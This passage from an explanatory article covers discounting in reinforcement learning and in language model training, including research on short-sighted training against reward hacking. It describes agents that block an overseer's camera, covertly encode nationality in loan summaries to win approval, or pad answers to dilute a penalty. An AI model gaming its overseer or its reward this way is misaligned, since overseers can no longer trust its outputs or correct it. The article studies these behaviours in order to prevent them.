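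Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents learned to bid normally under both methods, so the test was inconclusive.

The environments were small and designed to make this kind of hacking likely. The results show that the method can prevent it, but not how often the method would be needed in practice.

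### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained this way doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues said such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with their method. They proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

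The method does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. A designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The designer can also let the agent plan over a fixed number of steps and ignore everything after them. In the grid, a longer horizon improved performance but made the camera trick more likely. A longer horizon does not always improve performance. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

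### When the overseer forecasts badly

Dumping waste takes a single action, so making the agent short-sighted doesn't prevent it. Whether the factory dumps depends on whether the overseer foresees the leak and how much weight she gives to a harm 1,000 steps away. If she foresees a harm of 5 and gives it full weight, dumping is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent treats the waste. If she discounts the harm at 0.99 per step, it lowers her approval by only about 0.0002, and the agent dumps. The agent's own γ is 0 in both cases, so the difference comes from the overseer's discounting.

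Her forecast does not have to be exact, because any estimate of the harm above 1 leads to the right decision here. In the grid environment, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The agent had to plan further ahead to perform well when the errors were larger, but even with large errors they found a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

It is more serious when the overseer misses a harm. If she doesn't know that the waste will leak, her approval is 0 and the agent dumps it. An ordinary agent with a high γ could learn from the −5 in later training if the episodes were long enough. The short-sighted agent cannot, because the −5 counts only towards the action it takes when the harm occurs, a thousand steps after it dumped the waste.

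Letting the overseer see what happens could correct its forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan environment, where a fixed copy of the model completed each episode and its score served as the approval. The agent again learned to covertly encode nationality in its summaries, this time through their positive or negative tone.

The overseer can get help with her forecasts, for example from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But the bets have to be about the outcomes she cares about, not just the reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. Traders betting on the factory's measured reward would likewise ignore any harm to the town that the reward function omits.

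## The discount factor as a training setting

A designer may believe that a harm is equally bad whenever it occurs and still train her agent with γ = 0.99, because the agent learns poorly at higher values. Her γ then doesn't reflect how bad she thinks later harms are. Researchers distinguish the evaluation discount factor, γₑ, which is part of the goal and is used to measure how good a policy is, from the guidance discount factor, which the learning algorithm uses. If a designer would raise γ as soon as she had more data or a better algorithm, she is using it as a training setting.

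### Why a lower γ can score better

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that an agent planning with a model estimated from data can get a better policy by using a shorter horizon than the true one.

Suppose action A gives an immediate reward 1 higher than action B, and the futures after both are equally good. From its limited data, the agent overestimates the rewards that follow B by 0.05 per step, forever. At γ = 0.99 this error adds up to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the agent wrongly chooses B. At γ = 0.9 the error adds up to only 0.45, so the agent chooses A, which is also the better choice at γₑ = 0.99.

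Variance is error that depends on which data the agent collected, and bias is the systematic error from neglecting later rewards. Lowering γ reduces the variance and increases the bias. More data reduce the variance but not the bias, so the best guidance γ tends to rise as data accumulate. In the waste example at γ = 0.99, the bias equals nearly the whole harm, even if the agent's model of the leak is perfect.

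Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does inside temporal-difference learning. This method changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying that expression by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)

The first three terms are the ordinary update at γₑ with larger rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards 0, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which is used to limit extreme estimates based on few observations. It helps when the extreme estimates are mostly noise, but it also shrinks correct estimates of severe future harm.

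In 1,000 random 4-by-4 grid worlds with γₑ = 0.99, a lower guidance γ gave significantly more accurate value estimates when data were scarce. Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored the final policies without discounting. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, but a lower γ was generally better with less experience, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

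In the grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters helped about as much as lowering the discount factor. But using the penalty instead doesn't necessarily preserve the weight given to distant harms, because it can also lower the effective discount factor. If the agent stores one number per state and sees all states equally often, a penalty of λ = 0.05 reduces a γ of 0.99 to an effective factor of 0.99/1.1 = 0.9.

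*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from 2021, supports another interpretation. Planning with a lower γ gives the same policy as keeping the true γ and assuming that at each step the agent has a chance

ε = (true γ − lower γ) / true γ

of landing in a random state. If the true γ is 0.999 and the agent plans with 0.99, ε is 0.9%. The countdown to the leak then has only about one chance in 8,500 of running undisturbed for 1,000 steps. With equally many observations for every state, this is the same as starting from a prior assumption that all next states are equally likely. Data normally outweigh a prior in the end. This one grows in proportion to the data, so it never fades unless the designer raises γ.

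*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers agents that learn from a fixed set of data. A lower γ is useful when the data set is small or has poor coverage, but it again biases the policy. The paper also shows that a lower γ is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. That makes sense if rewards are never negative, because 0 is then the worst value that could replace part of the future, but replacing a future harm of 5 with 0 is optimistic.

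### The missing γᵗ

Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For the discounted return from the start, that direction is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · ψ(sₜ, aₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Here ψ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action at step t more likely. Discounting appears twice, in Q, which discounts the rewards that come after a decision, and in γᵗ, which discounts the decision itself for coming t steps after the start.

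Most modern code does not weight the decision at step t by γᵗ. If it did, a decision at step 1,000 would have a weight of 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would hardly learn from that decision. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for leaving out γᵗ.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that for any γ below 1, there are problems in which the shortened formula is not the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes the right first choice with probability p₁. That leads to a second choice, which the agent gets right with probability p₂. The reward is 1 if both choices are right and 0 otherwise. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, so its slope is γp₂ with respect to p₁ and γp₁ with respect to p₂. Dropping γᵗ changes the second slope to p₁, and no function has both γp₂ and p₁ as its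 slopes when γ is below 1.

If some smooth function had the slopes γp₂ in p₁ and p₁ in p₂, the first slope would have to change with p₂ at the same rate as the second changes with p₁. Those rates are γ and 1, so no single smooth objective has both slopes unless γ = 1. In effect, the update weights the same reward by γ when it adjusts the first choice and by 1 when it adjusts the second.

The result can be harmful. In another of their examples, γ is 0 and the agent has to use the same policy in every state. Always choosing the first action brings rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing the second brings −1, 2 and −100. The first action is better both for a short-sighted agent and in total. But the shortened update gives full weight to the second state's rewards of −2 and 2, which differ by more than the first state's 1 and −1. The update therefore pushes the agent towards always choosing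 the second action, the worst policy by either standard. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

They reviewed eight algorithms from a popular code library. All eight omit the factor γᵗ, and only one of the original papers points this out. In an October 2026 revision, they stress that the theorem covers the plain update but not every complete algorithm that omits γᵗ, because some reuse old data or modify the update in other ways. The plain update can still be a gradient in particular problems, and at γ = 1 the factor equals 1, so omitting it changes nothing. Methods without the factor often work well in practice, and nobody has fully explained why.

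In the factory example, leaving out γᵗ gives a decision to dump at step 500 as much influence on training as one at step 0, but Q still discounts the harm over the 1,000 steps that follow each decision. A reader who finds γ = 0.99 in code that omits γᵗ can't infer that the agent maximises the return discounted at 0.99, let alone that its designer wanted it to.

### Language models: γ = 1 and one reward at the end

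A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. The model usually receives a single reward at that point, for example from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

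According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language model training sets γ to 1. Answers have a finite length, so the return is finite even without discounting. If the final reward is R, the return from every token is also R, however long the answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, point out that common methods therefore credit or blame all actions in an episode equally, so useless steps get credit when the answer is correct.

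This γ applies per token within one answer, not per unit of time in the outside world. If a model advises the factory's owner in a 400-token answer, the leak comes long after the episode has ended, so even γ = 1 leaves it out, as with any cut-off. The leak can affect training only through the grader, whose forecast and discounting matter just as the overseer's did for the short-sighted agent. If she checks only whether the advice saves money, recommending dumping earns the full reward. An agent that takes many steps before she scores it may show her more consequences, but not a leak that hasn't happened yet.

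### What γ below 1 does to an answer

With γ below 1, the final reward R of an answer with T tokens is worth γ^(T−1)R at the first token, so longer answers earn less for the same R. Suppose a model can give a 100-token answer that is right 60% of the time or a 1,000-token answer that is right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the expected returns are 0.59 and 0.81, so the longer answer is better. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.54 and 0.33, so the shorter answer is better even though it is wrong more often. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.99955.

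If the final reward is negative, discounting favours longer responses. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 5 for recommending dumping shrinks to 4.5 after 100 tokens and to 1.8 after 1,000. A model that will give the bad advice anyway would get a higher return by padding its response. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise avoids this problem.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggested that reasoning models may need discounting, because they can write long chains of reasoning even for "What is 2+3=". It also proposed training one model with several discount factors, each tied to an instruction such as to work quickly or to take as much time as needed.

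Ayoub and colleagues, whose use of Blackwell optimality came up earlier, give each answer the reward

γᴷ · (reward for correctness) + (reward for correct formatting)

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning. They don't discount the formatting reward or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on school mathematics fell by about 0.5 to 1%, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes to the model, since strong discounting can teach it to stop early and forget how to reason.

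Besides school mathematics, they tested four models of modest size on harder problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and length is the mean number of tokens:

| Model | Test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Length at γ = 1 | Length with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
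| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

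Answers became 14% to 43% shorter, and accuracy rarely fell by much. The gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two more solved problems. For each model, Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed in these cases, but a designer has to search for it.

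Different rewards can need different discount factors. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports training with a separate γ for each reward. A low γ worked better for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on tokens close to the repeated text. The correctness reward worked better with a higher γ. When that γ was lowered, the model quickly gave up on any approach that did not seem to lead straight to a correct answer.

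### Discounting the lesson instead of the reward

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, leave the reward alone and discount how much the model learns from each token. The weight of token t is

exp( −α · (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₜ) )

where H is the model's uncertainty about each token on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength. The weight plays the same role as the missing γᵗ, except that it falls faster when the model is unsure. If H averages 0.01 and α is 0.5, the weight after 200 tokens is 0.37. In the selective version, only answers that score below the average for their prompt receive these weights, so the model learns from every token of a good answer in full.

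They tested both versions on school mathematics with two small models. On the larger model, the standard method ended at 84.6% accuracy, the basic version at 84.8% and the selective version at 84.6%. On the smaller model, the figures were 66.0%, 65.0% and 68.6%, in the same order. Each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

Chawla and colleagues emphasise stability. On the larger model, the selective version reduced the variance of the training reward by a factor of 3.6, but on the smaller model its variance was higher than the standard method's. The standard method's reported variance is also exactly the same on both models, and so is the basic version's. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the comparison needs checking.

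### Why the training γ does not reveal the model's time preference

A language model trained with γ = 1 does not necessarily give equal weight to all times. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 whenever it recommends $100 today over $200 next year. Training then teaches it to recommend the $100. If the grader rewards recommending the $200 instead, training teaches the opposite advice, even though γ is unchanged. A model trained with γ = 0.999 under this second grader would also learn to recommend the $200, because the two answers can be equally long, in which case γ favors neither.

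The model has also learned before this stage from a large amount of human writing, which contains both impatience and concern for later generations. Researchers have to test a model's choices to find out how it treats the future.

### Measuring a language model's patience

The usual test, taken from behavioural economics, is a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with various sums after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,250 after a year, for example, a dollar in a year has 0.8 times the weight of a dollar now. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, while the exponential fit got worse.

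*Utility Engineering* concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on future value. The curve's shape does not establish this, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbolic curve that gives a weight of 0.8 after one year gives 0.44 after five years and 0.004 after a thousand. A harm of 5 a thousand years away would then count as 0.02, too little to outweigh a gain of 1 today. It is also a guess that a curve measured over five years holds for a thousand.

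The main analysis in *Utility Engineering* left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, and there may be many such models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger relative to the delay. Most of the models did not, including several that reason before answering. For such models, a fitted discount rate only summarises inconsistent choices. Steering models towards sadness did not reliably restore the expected pattern.

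*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It reports the interest rate implied by each model's choices, along with a reliability score. A model that will wait a year only if the later sum is at least $110 has an implied rate of 10%. At the one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a lower implied rate than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and chose more consistently.

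The wording of that test matters because it tells the model that it is choosing for a user. A user who can invest $100 at 5% should take $100 now over $103 in a year, even if he has no pure time preference. A model that makes this choice for him may just be giving sound financial advice. Frederick's surveys, described earlier, found that people's apparent concern for future lives changed greatly with the question, and models may be no more consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls for checking whether a fitted discount function stays the same across contexts and comparing it with human choices.

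The amounts offered can also make a test too coarse. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) used eight questions, each a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount from 13 to 20 cents in one week. Anyone with a positive yearly discount rate below about 140% should take the earlier payment when both are 20 cents and wait in the other seven cases. The test therefore cannot distinguish a yearly rate of 0.1% from one of 100%, although the factory treats its waste at the first rate and dumps it at the second.

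Choices about money may also be a poor guide to choices about harm. A model could require 10% interest on a user's behalf and still refuse to recommend dumping because it follows a rule against poisoning rivers. A more direct test would describe the same harm occurring after 10, 100 and 1,000 years, vary the gain from dumping, and repeat each question in different words.
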